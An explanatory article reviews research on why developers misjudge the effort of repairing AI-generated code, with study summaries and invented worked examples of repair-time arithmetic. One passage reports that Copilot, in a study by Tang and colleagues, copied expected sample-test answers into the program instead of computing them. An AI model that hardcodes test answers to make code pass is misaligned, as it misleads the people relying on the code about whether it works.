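# Why developers underestimate the effort of debugging AI-generated code

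## What does it mean to underestimate the work of debugging AI-generated code?

Developers underestimate the work of debugging AI-generated code when they expect the repair to take less time than it does. This often happens when they see that a piece of generated code is nearly right and allow a few minutes to fix it, then spend an hour on it or give up and write the code themselves. They can make this mistake even with a tool that saves them a good deal of time overall. Developers who find generated code slow to repair, and plan for that, are not underestimating the work.

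### What coding assistants do

A coding assistant is any AI tool that writes or changes program code at a developer's request. Early ones completed lines of code. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested code at the cursor as the developer typed, and the developer either accepted the suggestion with a keystroke or kept typing. According to *Programming by Chat* (2026), that first version worked only within a single file and could not run code.

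Chat tools followed in 2022 with ChatGPT, which let a developer describe a function in ordinary sentences and get the whole function back. Cursor and later versions of Copilot added chat to the code editor, where the model could draw on more of the project. *Echoes of AI* (2025) notes that developers often use chat tools to produce larger amounts of code than they got from completion tools. Developers then have more code to read before they can rely on it, and some don't read it. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting generated code without looking at the changes and pasting error messages back into the chat without working out their cause.

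A coding agent is a coding assistant that edits files, runs programs and corrects its own errors over many steps without constant input. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) treats the arrival of Devin in 2024 as the milestone, and compares how agents work to a human programmer's cycle of editing, running and debugging. Agents are now widely used. Five leading agents produced more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in six months, according to a count cited in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily.

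*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) groups completion and chat as "copilots", tools that help a developer who stays in command, and treats agents separately. An agent that runs tests removes some of its own faults before a person sees the code. The developer may have to wait for those corrections, but the wait is not repair time, which is the time a person spends finding, fixing and rechecking faults in generated code. The person handles only the faults that the agent missed or could not fix, so a finding about copilots may not apply to agents.

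### What debugging involves

*Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) quotes a standard definition of debugging: "To detect, locate, and correct faults in a computer program". In practice, a developer notices that the program misbehaves, locates the cause, changes the code, and runs the program again to check the fix.

Verification is a separate step that comes before debugging. It means reading or testing generated code to decide whether it is correct, and it takes time even when the code is fine. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) warns that careful evaluation may cancel the productivity gains the tools promise. Developers seem to care how hard this checking is. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it.

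Developers spend most of their debugging time finding out what is wrong. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) studied twelve professional developers, five of them through live-streamed recordings, as they worked through 17 debugging tasks in their own codebases. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the fault, 57% working out what the program was doing and why, 13% writing the fix, and 18% checking it. The longest task took 2 hours 25 minutes and concerned a deadlock (parts of a program waiting on each other forever) in operating-system code that the developer barely knew. The developer spent 52 minutes finding which change had introduced the fault, and eventually discovered that the latest version already contained a fix, so none of the time went on writing one.

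Developers also repeat these steps. Li and Coblenz counted an average of 1.65 rounds of fixing and checking per task, and in nine of the 17 tasks the developer tested a first fix and then had to go back to working out the cause. The sample is small and excludes live-streams in which AI did most of the debugging, so their percentages describe ordinary debugging by people and should not be read as a breakdown for generated code.

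A developer who has just noticed a fault can't easily tell how long it will take to debug. Starr and Storey describe a study by Alaboudi and LaToza in which 89 debugging episodes from live-streamed programming lasted between five seconds and two hours.

Debugging code that someone else wrote adds a fifth step, understanding the code. One of Li and Coblenz's participants, who was debugging a personal project, said that debugging is much harder for someone who has never touched the code, and compared it to archaeology. In an experiment by Böhme and colleagues, twelve professionals diagnosed 27 real faults and rated four of them very difficult because parts of the code had no documentation. Starr and Storey take this to mean that the professionals struggled to infer what the original programmers had intended.

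*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) points out that a developer repairing generated code must reconstruct the purpose of each part without any record of the design. When a person wrote the code, a colleague can sometimes ask them about it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of how students respond to faulty AI code, asked students for their impressions but did not test their understanding on this point. About 64% agreed that they understand code they wrote themselves better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

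*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* puts the steps into a formula. With "recheck" for the final test, it reads:

repair time = understand + n × (identify + fix) + recheck

Here n is the number of attempts, typically two or three when the fault is a missing dependency (an outside library that the program needs but does not list). In an invented example, understanding the code takes 10 minutes, identifying a fault takes 4, fixing it takes 2 and rechecking takes 3. The total is 19 minutes for one attempt and 31 for three. A developer who thinks only of the fix expects 2 minutes. Even 31 is probably too low, because the formula counts a single recheck at the end, but the developers Li and Coblenz observed rechecked after each fix. Moving the recheck inside the brackets raises the total for three attempts to 37 minutes, which still assumes that the developer understood the code correctly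 the first time.

### Three judgments about time

A developer can misjudge this work at three moments. The first is before the task starts, when the developer forecasts how long it will take. A useful forecast for a task involving AI needs two estimates, the time with the assistant and the time without it, because the expected saving is the difference between them, and either estimate can be wrong.

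When generated code has a fault, the developer must decide during the task whether to keep repairing it, ask the assistant for another version, or delete it and write the code by hand. That decision should compare the time the repair still needs with the time the alternative needs, ignoring time already spent. Developers underestimate the work here when they think the repair is nearly done and it is not. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, the Copilot study that named the underestimation, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) observed this mistake in people who had recognized the fault and got stuck fixing it.

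A retrospective estimate is a judgment, made after the work is done, of how much time the assistant saved or added. Even then, the developer has done the task only one way. Someone who used an assistant knows roughly how long the task took but can only guess how long it would have taken by hand.

A developer can make one of these judgments well and another badly, so evidence about one does not settle the others. Suppose a developer allows 15 minutes for a repair, sees after 15 minutes that it will take another hour, and rewrites the function by hand in 20 minutes. Rewriting was a good decision even though the forecast was poor. Another developer may forecast a week's work quite well and still lose an afternoon to one fault that was never worth repairing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by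 the research organization METR, reports developers' forecasts and retrospective estimates, but neither shows directly whether those developers abandoned bad code at the right moment.

### How a developer can be faster and still wrong

Calibration is how closely estimates match later measurements. Estimates can match in one respect but not another. For example, a developer may quite reliably predict which tasks will take longer and still underestimate the time for all of them.

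For the effect of AI on time, Becker and colleagues use a simple ratio:

change in completion time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

The result is the percentage change in time, not speed, so a positive result means that work was slower with AI and a negative one means that it was faster. At −50%, a task takes half as long, which is a doubling of speed. At 0%, the assistant makes no difference, and at +100%, the task takes twice as long.

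Suppose a developer knows that a task takes 100 minutes by hand. With an assistant, she expects it to take 50 minutes: 20 for writing prompts and waiting, 15 for verification and 15 for repair. The repair takes 45 minutes instead, and she finishes in 80. The change in completion time is −20%, against her forecast of −50%, so the assistant helped her but she overestimated the saving by 30 minutes. This is a speedup illusion, which means predicting that AI will save more time than it does, even if it does save some. The table compares her case with three others, each against the same 100 minutes by hand.

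| Case | Forecast with AI | Actual with AI | Forecast change | Actual change | Repair time, forecast and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair overruns | 50 min | 80 min | −50% | −20% | 15 and 45 min |
| Repair overruns badly | 50 min | 110 min | −50% | +10% | 15 and 75 min |
| Prompting overruns | 50 min | 80 min | −50% | −20% | 15 and 15 min |
| Slow, as expected | 120 min | 120 min | +20% | +20% | 85 and 85 min |

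People often confuse three claims: that AI slows the developer down, that she overrates the assistant, and that she underestimates debugging. In the table, AI slows her down in two cases, when repair overruns badly and when the work is as slow as she expected. She overrates the assistant in every case except when the work is as slow as she expected, a pace she might accept because the work is less tiring. She underestimates debugging only in the two cases where repair overruns. When prompting overruns, she is just as wrong about the total time, but her estimate of the repair is exact. Distinguishing that case from the one where repair overruns by half an hour requires a minute-by-minute record of what she was doing, because total times don't show the difference.

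Opinion surveys do not separate the claims either. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) covers an earlier edition of the survey, in which 66% of respondents reported encountering AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite" and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code was more time-consuming. These answers suggest that debugging is a common burden, but they do not show that anyone underestimated it. Some of the respondents who complained may now allow for the extra work.

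A developer can also underestimate how long tasks take in general while correctly judging the proportion of time an AI assistant saves. Suppose she expects a task to take 80 minutes by hand and 40 with an assistant, and the true figures are 100 and 50. Both forecasts are 20% too low, but she correctly predicted that the assistant would halve the time. Comparing only the forecast with AI to the actual time with AI would make this look like overconfidence in the tool.

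In the invented cases, both times are known. Nobody can do a real task twice from a fresh start, so researchers have to estimate the missing time. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks or people get the AI tool, so that apart from luck the two groups differ only in the tool. In a within-subjects study, each participant works under both conditions, usually on different tasks, so the study compares each person with themselves. Results from either design usually come with a confidence interval, a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, commonly 95%. If a trial measured a change of −10% with an interval from −30% to +10%, its data would fit either a large saving or a modest loss.

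## Where was the underestimate first observed?

Vaithilingam and colleagues reported the underestimate in 2022, after watching 24 programmers use an early version of GitHub Copilot. That version is now outdated. Codex, the OpenAI model behind it, wrote fully correct code on its first try for only 29% of unseen programming problems, while *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* notes that current models often solve introductory exercises outright. The study still matters because it is the source of the claim that programmers misjudge the effort of repairing generated code, and its evidence for that claim is weaker than some later citations suggest.

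### The experiment

The participants came from the mailing lists of two research universities. Twenty-three were students, eight of them working on doctorates, and one was a software engineer. All but one had programmed for at least two years.

Each participant did one Python task with Copilot and a different one with Intellisense, the ordinary code completion in the same editor. Intellisense lists valid next words or symbols, and the programmer picks one. Copilot could suggest several lines at once, and participants could steer it by writing comments in the code. Participants could search the web with either tool, so the study compared Copilot with the way many people already worked, by looking things up and adapting what they found.

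The easy task was to delete the first and last columns of a data file. The medium task was to collect the address of every link on a web page, and the hard one was to draw a scatter plot with a given size, date format and title. Eight participants did each task with each tool, and the researchers randomized the order to cancel out practice effects. Anyone who had not finished after 20 minutes failed the task.

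| Task | Finished with Intellisense | Average time | Finished with Copilot | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a data file (easy) | 8 of 8 | 7:01 | 8 of 8 | 6:11 |
| Collect links (medium) | 8 of 8 | 11:44 | 6 of 8 | 11:56 |
| Draw a plot (hard) | 6 of 8 | 13:36 | 5 of 8 | 11:06 |
| All tasks | 22 of 24 | 10:23 | 19 of 24 | 9:18 |

Five participants failed with Copilot and two with Intellisense. Chance could easily explain that difference, since seven failures would split at least this unevenly about four times in ten if the tool had no effect. The average completion time was about 10% shorter with Copilot (9:18, against 10:23 with Intellisense), but a gap at least that large would appear in about half of such experiments even if the tools were equally fast (p = 0.53).

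The averages also leave out unfinished sessions, of which Copilot had more, and one Intellisense session that lasted 23:13. That leaves 19 Copilot times and 21 Intellisense times. If each missing session counts as 20 minutes, the averages become 11:32 with Copilot and 11:35 with Intellisense, and the one-minute advantage almost disappears. The true averages could favor either tool, because nobody knows how much longer the people who ran out of time would have needed.

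Copilot may still have helped. The session times behind the published averages give a 95% confidence interval from about four and a half minutes faster with Copilot to about two and a half minutes slower. For tasks that took around ten minutes, that is consistent with either a large time saving or a substantial slowdown.

The participants' opinions were much clearer. Nineteen of the 24 preferred Copilot, and 23 called it more helpful than Intellisense. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the helpfulness of Copilot's code at 6.16 on average, against 4.45 for Intellisense, a statistically significant difference. For four participants, Copilot wrote nearly the whole program and they had little or nothing to fix.

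Many of the reasons participants gave for preferring Copilot had little to do with speed. They liked having a starting point instead of a blank file, and one participant, P1, said that even incorrect code pointed in the right direction. Only ten felt more confident about Copilot's code than about Intellisense's suggestions. Seven mentioned that Copilot can save time, but the study reports no estimates in minutes to compare with the measured times. Participants could therefore prefer Copilot without misjudging its speed.

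### The failed repairs

The claim that programmers underestimate repairs is based on three of the five failed Copilot sessions. Vaithilingam and colleagues reviewed the recordings to find out why each participant had failed. In those three sessions, Copilot had written faulty code, and the participants noticed the fault and tried to fix it but ran out of time. The researchers call this a "debugging rabbit hole". They attribute the other two Copilot failures to inexperience with the relevant Python libraries and the editor's debugging features, and both Intellisense failures to inexperience with a plotting library.

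The paper describes only one of the three sessions in any detail. In that session, P20 was collecting links from a web page, and Copilot suggested using a regular expression, a pattern for finding matching text. Such a pattern is very hard to get right for web pages because a link's address can be in single or double quotation marks, other information can come before it, and the link can run over two lines. A pattern that handles one of these cases may miss another.

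Parsing the page's HTML would have been a better method. A parsing library reads the page as a structure of nested elements, so the programmer can get every link's address regardless of how the text is laid out. P20 overlooked this option, stuck with the regular expression, and still had no working pattern after 20 minutes. The main problem was Copilot's approach, which correcting individual lines did not change.

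Other studies of Copilot describe similar sessions. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), a beginner, P21, accepted a suggestion that created a separate variable for each of a handful of inputs, although the exercise allowed any number of them. Copilot later suggested a correct loop, but by then P21 no longer understood what the program needed. When asked afterwards, P21 said Copilot had been helpful.

P9, a participant in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), had a much smaller fault to fix. Copilot had opened a file in read-only mode, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. Opening the file in a different mode would have removed the error, but P9 did not work out the cause, spent a long time adding an unrelated file operation, and never completed the task. P9's repair was long because the fault was hard to find, rather than because the method was bad, as in P20's case.

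### What participants did with faulty code

Twelve of the 24 participants in the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues tried to repair faulty suggestions. They found it difficult because they had not written the code, and five of them were willing to try only if the code was easy to read. One participant, P7, said that not having written the code left them with no initial sense of where a bug might be. P7 had no idea what was causing the last bug in the program and ended up restructuring the code.

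Another seven said they would rewrite the code themselves rather than try to repair it. P13 thought that deleting it all was easier than reading and changing it. P1 threw away a complete function and started over because several parts made no sense to them. These people evidently did not expect repairs to be easy. Some may have overestimated the effort and discarded code that needed only a two-minute fix, but nobody measured how long those repairs would have taken.

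The researchers also observed eight instances of over-reliance, in which participants accepted code without checking it properly. P8 accepted a suggestion, saying, "I guess I will take its word." P20 said of one piece of code, "Not exactly sure what this does. I'll figure it out later." P20 used Copilot for only one task, so the remark comes from the session with the regular expression, but the study does not say whether it was about that code. Some participants later found errors in code they had accepted and spent a lot of time debugging it.

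Over-reliance is a different error from underestimating a repair. Participants who skip verification have not yet seen a fault, so they have no repair to estimate. The three participants who got stuck could misjudge the work ahead only after they recognized that the code was wrong. One person can make both errors in turn, as P20 may have done.

Trying to repair faulty code is often sensible. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* reports on 917 students in an introductory C course who wrote prompts for an AI model and then had to get the resulting code to pass hidden tests. When the generated code was correct, the course software usually replaced it with a version containing a small fault. Students edited the code directly more often after these planted faults than after their own prompts had produced failing code, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. The instructors had warned them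 to expect mistakes, and students could rarely finish by prompting alone, so their choices don't show what people do without such warnings and constraints. The results still suggest that a small, local fault is often worth fixing by hand, and that the twelve participants who tried to repair Copilot's code were not wrong to make the attempt.

### How far the evidence supports an underestimate

Vaithilingam and colleagues inferred the underestimate from what people did, without asking them to forecast how long a repair would take. Someone who keeps repairing until time runs out presumably thought the fix was close. That is a reasonable reading of the recordings, but there are others.

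A recording of a programmer persisting with a repair doesn't show whether they underestimated it. Suppose the repair needs 25 more minutes and a rewrite needs 10. A programmer who expects the repair to take 8 minutes will keep going, but so will one who correctly expects 25 minutes and thinks a rewrite would take 40. A third programmer might never think of rewriting, and so may persist however long they expect the repair to take. P20 seems close to this last case, since the researchers say that P20 overlooked the better solution.

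The time limit makes the behavior harder to interpret. A participant with five minutes left and no other plan loses nothing by continuing to work on a broken pattern. At work, the same person could stop, ask a colleague or come back to it the next day, so persisting would take time they could use better.

The three sessions are also a biased sample, because the researchers noticed them when they ended in failure. The results would not show whether another participant correctly expected a fix to take three minutes. At least seven of the twelve people who attempted repairs must have finished their task, because only five Copilot users failed. The study therefore shows that a few people got badly stuck on repairs, but not whether participants underestimated repairs on average, or by how much.

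A more direct test would be to stop participants when they first notice a fault, ask how many minutes the fix will take, and time it. Researchers in later trials did ask participants about time, but for whole tasks, and the errors went in both directions. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes one Copilot trial in which participants estimated their gain at about 35%, while the measured gain was 56%.

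*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) summarizes the experiment and lists among its main findings that "participants underestimated the repair-effort required" when the generated code was buggy. The summary does not mention that the finding came from three sessions, or that nobody had recorded an estimate.

### Did debugging use up the time saved?

Copilot sometimes wrote a whole program in one go, but it did not make participants clearly faster. Vaithilingam and colleagues proposed that participants got code more quickly from Copilot than from a web search, but lost the time again in debugging because Copilot's code was more often faulty. They argued that code from the web is generally free of bugs, comes with explanations and discussion, and needs only small edits such as new variable names. They considered this explanation plausible but did not test it.

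*Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (Brandt, Guo and colleagues, 2009) supports part of the argument. In one of the studies, 20 Stanford students built a chat room with free use of the web, and they copied about a third of their code from web pages. Students looking up a detail of something they already understood typically trusted the code they found and often didn't test it right away. The code was usually correct, but they often introduced small mistakes when adapting it. Web code therefore needs repairs too, and participants using Intellisense presumably spent some time on them. The explanation holds only if repairing Copilot's code took enough extra time to cancel out what participants saved on searching and typing.

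The recordings might have settled this, but the researchers did not publish how participants divided their time. Their best evidence that debugging consumed time is the three sessions that ended in failed repairs. Those sessions are not included in the average times, which cover only participants who finished. Debugging may well have slowed those participants too, but the study does not report how long they spent on it.

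The result also resembles that of an earlier experiment in which faulty code is a less obvious explanation. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig, 2021) tested a tool that predates Copilot. A programmer typed a request in English, such as "reverse a list", and the tool offered up to seven short pieces of generated code and seven from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The researchers analyzed 31 participants, including 12 software engineers and 11 computer science students. Each was assigned four Python tasks to do with the tool and four without, from a pool of 14. Vaithilingam and colleagues later took their three tasks from this pool.

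Xu and colleagues expected the tool to make people faster, but they estimated that tasks took 16 seconds longer with it (standard error 196 seconds). This gives a 95% confidence interval from about six minutes faster to nearly seven minutes slower, on tasks meant to take 15 to 40 minutes. Correctness scores were 0.44 points higher out of 10 with the tool, which was also not statistically significant. Fifteen participants rated the experience as neutral, fifteen as at least somewhat positive and one as somewhat negative.

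Participants changed the generated code very little once they had chosen it. The median edit was a single token (one word or symbol), and the mean was about five. If those figures are right, repairing the chosen code probably took little time, but participants were not measurably faster. They still searched the web, though 2.8 fewer times per task on average. They may also have lost time on requests that returned nothing useful, which the researchers did not record. Xu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, that the tasks may not have suited the tool, and that the tool was not yet good enough. The Copilot study had fewer participants and fewer tasks, so its sample may also have been too small. The lack of a clear difference in time is therefore weak evidence that debugging cancelled out a time saving.

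In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of Copilot. They asked ten undergraduates to add features to an unfamiliar web application and classified their activity second by second. With Copilot, the students finished tasks 35% faster and spent 11% less time writing code by hand and 12% less time searching the web. All ten worked without Copilot first and then did a very similar task with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

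## Why does generated code take longer to fix than it seems it will?

A developer can know how often an assistant's code fails and how long a typical repair takes, and still expect to save far more time than she does. Part of the reason is arithmetic, which is easiest to see by adding up the time a task takes with AI.

### What repairs add to the average task

Every task done with AI involves prompting, waiting and verification. Only some tasks also involve a repair, so the average cost of repairs depends on how often the code is faulty:

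expected time with AI = prompting and waiting + verification + (chance of a fault × mean repair time)

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an assistant, prompting, waiting and checking together take 15 minutes, and 40% of outputs need repair. Of every four repairs, three take 30 minutes each and one takes 270. A developer who plans on the typical repair expects to spend 15 + 0.4 × 30 = 27 minutes per task, saving 33 minutes (55%). But the mean repair time is (3 × 30 + 270) ÷ 4 = 90 minutes, so she spends an average of 15 + 0.4 × 90 = 51 minutes per task and saves only 9 minutes (15%).

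The assistant stops saving time when the average repair reaches (60 − 15) ÷ 0.4 = 112.5 minutes, which would happen here if the long repair took 360 minutes instead of 270. It would also save no time if repairs still averaged 90 minutes but half of all outputs needed one, because she would then spend an average of 60 minutes per task, as long as by hand.

This developer is right about how often the code fails and how long the usual repair takes, but she ignores the one repair in four that takes nine times as long. Real developers may also expect too few faults or underestimate even an ordinary repair. Researchers have suggested several reasons for such underestimates, some explaining why repairs are long and others why they look short. Explaining an underestimate takes both kinds, because a developer who knows that repairs are long can plan for them.

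### Repairing code without a mental model

A programmer who writes a function builds a mental model of what each part does and why it is there. When the function fails, the programmer can use that model to decide where to look. Someone repairing generated code has to build that model first.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed 28 people, mostly students, checking and fixing code written by an early version of Copilot. The code contained 12 faults across three small Java projects, and participants had 20 minutes for each project. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and a plug-in logged their actions in the editor. On average, they fixed about half of the faults.

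Several participants said in interviews that they missed knowing the author's reasoning. P1 pointed out that you can ask a human programmer about their ideas. In one project, Copilot had copied the expected answers for the sample tests into the program instead of computing them. P21 noticed the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the code and thought they must have some special meaning. That is a sensible way to read a colleague's code, in which an odd choice often has a reason, but these numbers had no special meaning.

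No group in the experiment repaired code written by people, so participants could only compare debugging Copilot's code with other debugging they remembered. Unfamiliar code may even have an advantage, as one participant (P4) said they would repeat the same mistakes when debugging their own code, whereas Copilot approached the problem differently.

A more recent paper, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested what developers understand after using an AI assistant. The experiment included 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the work, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67%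 for the others. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether developers could spot and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI did better because they got more practice. Their median developer ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while the median developer in the AI group ran into one. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result needs to be replicated.

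How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four developers who kept asking it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes on average and scored 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups are small, and because the developers chose their own approach, the difference may have arisen because the first four found the tasks harder.

The quiz did not measure how long developers took to repair generated code or how long they expected to take. It also covered a new library, which required more learning than most daily work does. The AI group seems to have been partly aware of the problem, since it reported learning less than the other group. Developers who know they understand little can allow more time for repairs. A missing mental model can therefore explain why repairs are slow, but not why developers expect them to be quick.

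*Echoes of AI* provides some evidence against another possible explanation, that generated code is slow to fix because it is badly written. In the experiment, developers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. Then 75 other developers each received one of those solutions at random and added another feature without AI. Those who started from AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who started from code written without AI took a median of 173 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster with the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower (p = 0.56).

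So the second developers were not clearly slower with AI-assisted code, and may have been faster. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. With 75 people, it had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also rough, because about half of the participants across the two phases took breaks, and the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of their working time.

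Even a precise result would not show what a developer loses by not having written the code herself. Everyone in the second phase worked on someone else's code, so the experiment compares the quality of two kinds of unfamiliar code. The solutions had also passed acceptance tests before the second developers saw them, so the first developers had already fixed the faults those tests could catch.

### Code that looks right when it is wrong

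Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that faults in generated code are unusually hard to see. When a person makes a mistake, a colleague who thinks about the problem differently will often notice it. A language model produces code by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code.

Spinellis also argues that reviewers overrate their understanding of the code they read. A programmer who has to change unfamiliar code by hand cannot get far without understanding it, but a generated change can pass every automatic test before anyone understands it, with no sign to the reviewer that their understanding is incomplete. Psychologists have found that people also greatly overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers, an error called the illusion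 of explanatory depth.

Understanding the code is the first step of a repair, and often a large one. A developer who has read a tidy, well-commented function may feel that she already understands it and has only the fix left, so she could underestimate how long the repair will take.

Some of Tang and colleagues' results fit this account. Eleven of the 28 participants praised the style or readability of Copilot's code, even though it was full of faults. The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written it. Of the other 14, 11 never realized. The informed group fixed 58% of the faults, compared with 45% for the other group (p = 0.04), and reported putting in more effort. Perhaps they looked harder because they trusted the code less.

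But other faults in the same projects were obvious. Copilot gave the lions in a zoo program feathers, and participants called such errors ridiculous. Spinellis offers an argument but no measurements, and the research on explanatory depth was about devices, not code. Plausible code also does more to explain why people accept faults than why they misjudge repairs. They accept faults partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough independent checking. Once a test fails, the developer knows the code is wrong, however tidy it looks. She may still assume that neat code can only have a small problem, but neither Spinellis nor Tang and colleagues tested this. Researchers could test it by putting the same fault into a tidy program and a messy one and asking developers how long each repair will take.

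### Checking put off until later

Developers can also postpone verification, which makes accepting code seem quicker than it is. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers from one large organization using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Each programmer did one task, which took 12 minutes on average. The programmers then watched recordings of their own screens and labeled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, editing a suggestion or waiting for one.

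Programmers using Copilot spent 22.4% of the average session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14.1% writing new code. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3% of the session, and everything programmers did only because they were using Copilot, including prompting and waiting, took 51.5%. These figures describe a completion tool from 2022 and can't be assumed to hold for today's agents, but they show how much of the work can happen before and after the code appears.

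Programmers used one label 61 times to mark when they accepted a suggestion without fully checking it but intended to check it afterwards. Some wanted to see the code in color, because Copilot displayed its suggestions in gray. Others were accepting a longer piece of code line by line and could not judge it until it was complete. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

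The postponed checks took much longer than the first glance. When Mozannar and colleagues counted only the time before acceptance, programmers seemed to spend an average of 3.3 seconds on each of these suggestions. Including the later checks raised the average to 15.2 seconds. A programmer who estimates the time a suggestion takes by how quickly she accepted it would therefore leave out most of the time she spent checking it.

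However, some edits aren't repairs, since someone who accepts half a function has to finish it even if every line is correct. Programmers may also have put off checking the suggestions that already looked doubtful, in which case the delay did not cause the extra editing. The delays in this study lasted seconds or minutes, but on a real project a fault can surface weeks later, when the developer has forgotten what she asked for.

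Some faults surface only after the software is in use. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports on a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google team that studies how organizations deliver software. Heavier AI use was associated with more changes that teams had to roll back or patch after release. The survey cannot show that AI caused those failures, because heavy users may differ from other teams in other ways. If a colleague patches the code, the developer who accepted it may leave that work out of her estimate of the time the assistant saved.

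### Switching between reading, writing and debugging

Working with an assistant breaks a task into many small pieces. The most common pattern Mozannar and colleagues found was a loop in which programmers wrote some code, stopped to verify a suggestion, and went back to writing. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants kept looking back and forth between the code and the comments above it, which contained the prompts. They were probably checking whether Copilot had followed the prompts. One participant, P3, called the switching between instructions and code "annoying and challenging".

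Asking an AI assistant for help also takes time. Some developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment spent up to 11 of their 35 minutes writing questions for the assistant, and a single question could take six minutes.

Developers estimating a repair are likely to allow for finding the fault and changing the code, but less likely to allow for rereading the prompt, waiting for another suggestion, and remembering what they were doing before it arrived. Each of these extra steps is short, but a repair may involve dozens of them.

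The evidence that switching matters is weak, because none of these studies measured how much time it added. Programmers also switch between activities when they work without AI, and Mozannar and colleagues didn't record any sessions without it for comparison. Fourteen of their 21 programmers agreed that Copilot helped them stay in the flow and search less for information, so it may have removed some interruptions while adding others. METR's activity records are better evidence of how AI changes the way developers spend their time, because they cover longer tasks with and without it.

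### A few very long repairs

Debugging times vary widely, as they did in the live-streamed episodes that Alaboudi and LaToza collected. When a few episodes take much longer than the rest, the mean is well above the median, so a developer who plans for a typical case will set aside too little time on average.

The checking times from Mozannar and colleagues show this on a small scale. For suggestions that programmers had accepted without fully checking them, the median total checking time was 6.5 seconds and the mean was 15.2 seconds.

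In the invented example, ten average tasks include six that take 15 minutes, three that take 45 and one that takes 285. Writing the code by hand takes 60 minutes per task, so the assistant saves a total of 315 minutes on nine of the tasks and loses 225 on the tenth. The developer could remember every task accurately and still feel, correctly, that the assistant nearly always helps. She might also have avoided long repairs by luck. If one task in ten leads to a long repair, she has about a 35% chance of doing ten tasks without one, and her 27-minute plan would then fit her experience quite well.

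Nobody knows whether real repairs of generated code are this uneven. The 270-minute repair is hypothetical, and the widest range of measured times comes from ordinary debugging. Laboratory studies are poorly suited to measuring this because they are too short. Vaithilingam and colleagues ended each task after 20 minutes, as did Tang and colleagues, so neither study could have recorded a repair that took an afternoon.

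Some repairs take much longer than most, so developers who plan for a typical repair can underestimate the work. Long repairs also happen in code that people write themselves, so developers have had many chances to learn that debugging sometimes goes badly. There is no reason to expect uneven repair times to cause worse underestimates with AI-generated code unless it needs more of the very long repairs or makes them harder to recognize.

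### When to abandon a repair

A long repair takes so much time only because the developer sees it through. She is better off abandoning it when she expects the rest of the repair to take longer than the best alternative. She could write the code by hand or ask the assistant for a new version, though the estimate for a new version has to include the prompting, the checking and the chance of another repair. The time she has already spent does not belong in the comparison, because she cannot get it back.

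The table applies three policies to the invented example, assuming that writing the code by hand still takes 60 minutes.

| What the developer does when she finds a fault | Average time per task | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code, however long it takes | 51 min | 9 min |
| Deletes it at once and writes it by hand | 39 min | 21 min |
| Repairs for 30 minutes, then writes it by hand | 33 min | 27 min |

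In this example, the developer does best to try a repair for 30 minutes, because three in four repairs are finished by then. A repair that is still unfinished needs another 240 minutes, so it is faster for her to stop and spend 60 minutes writing the code herself. Real repairs don't fall into two such clear groups, and she can't know in advance which kind she has. But when most repairs are short and a few are very long, an overrun suggests a long one. She should then expect more remaining work than she did at the start, even though she feels closer to the end.

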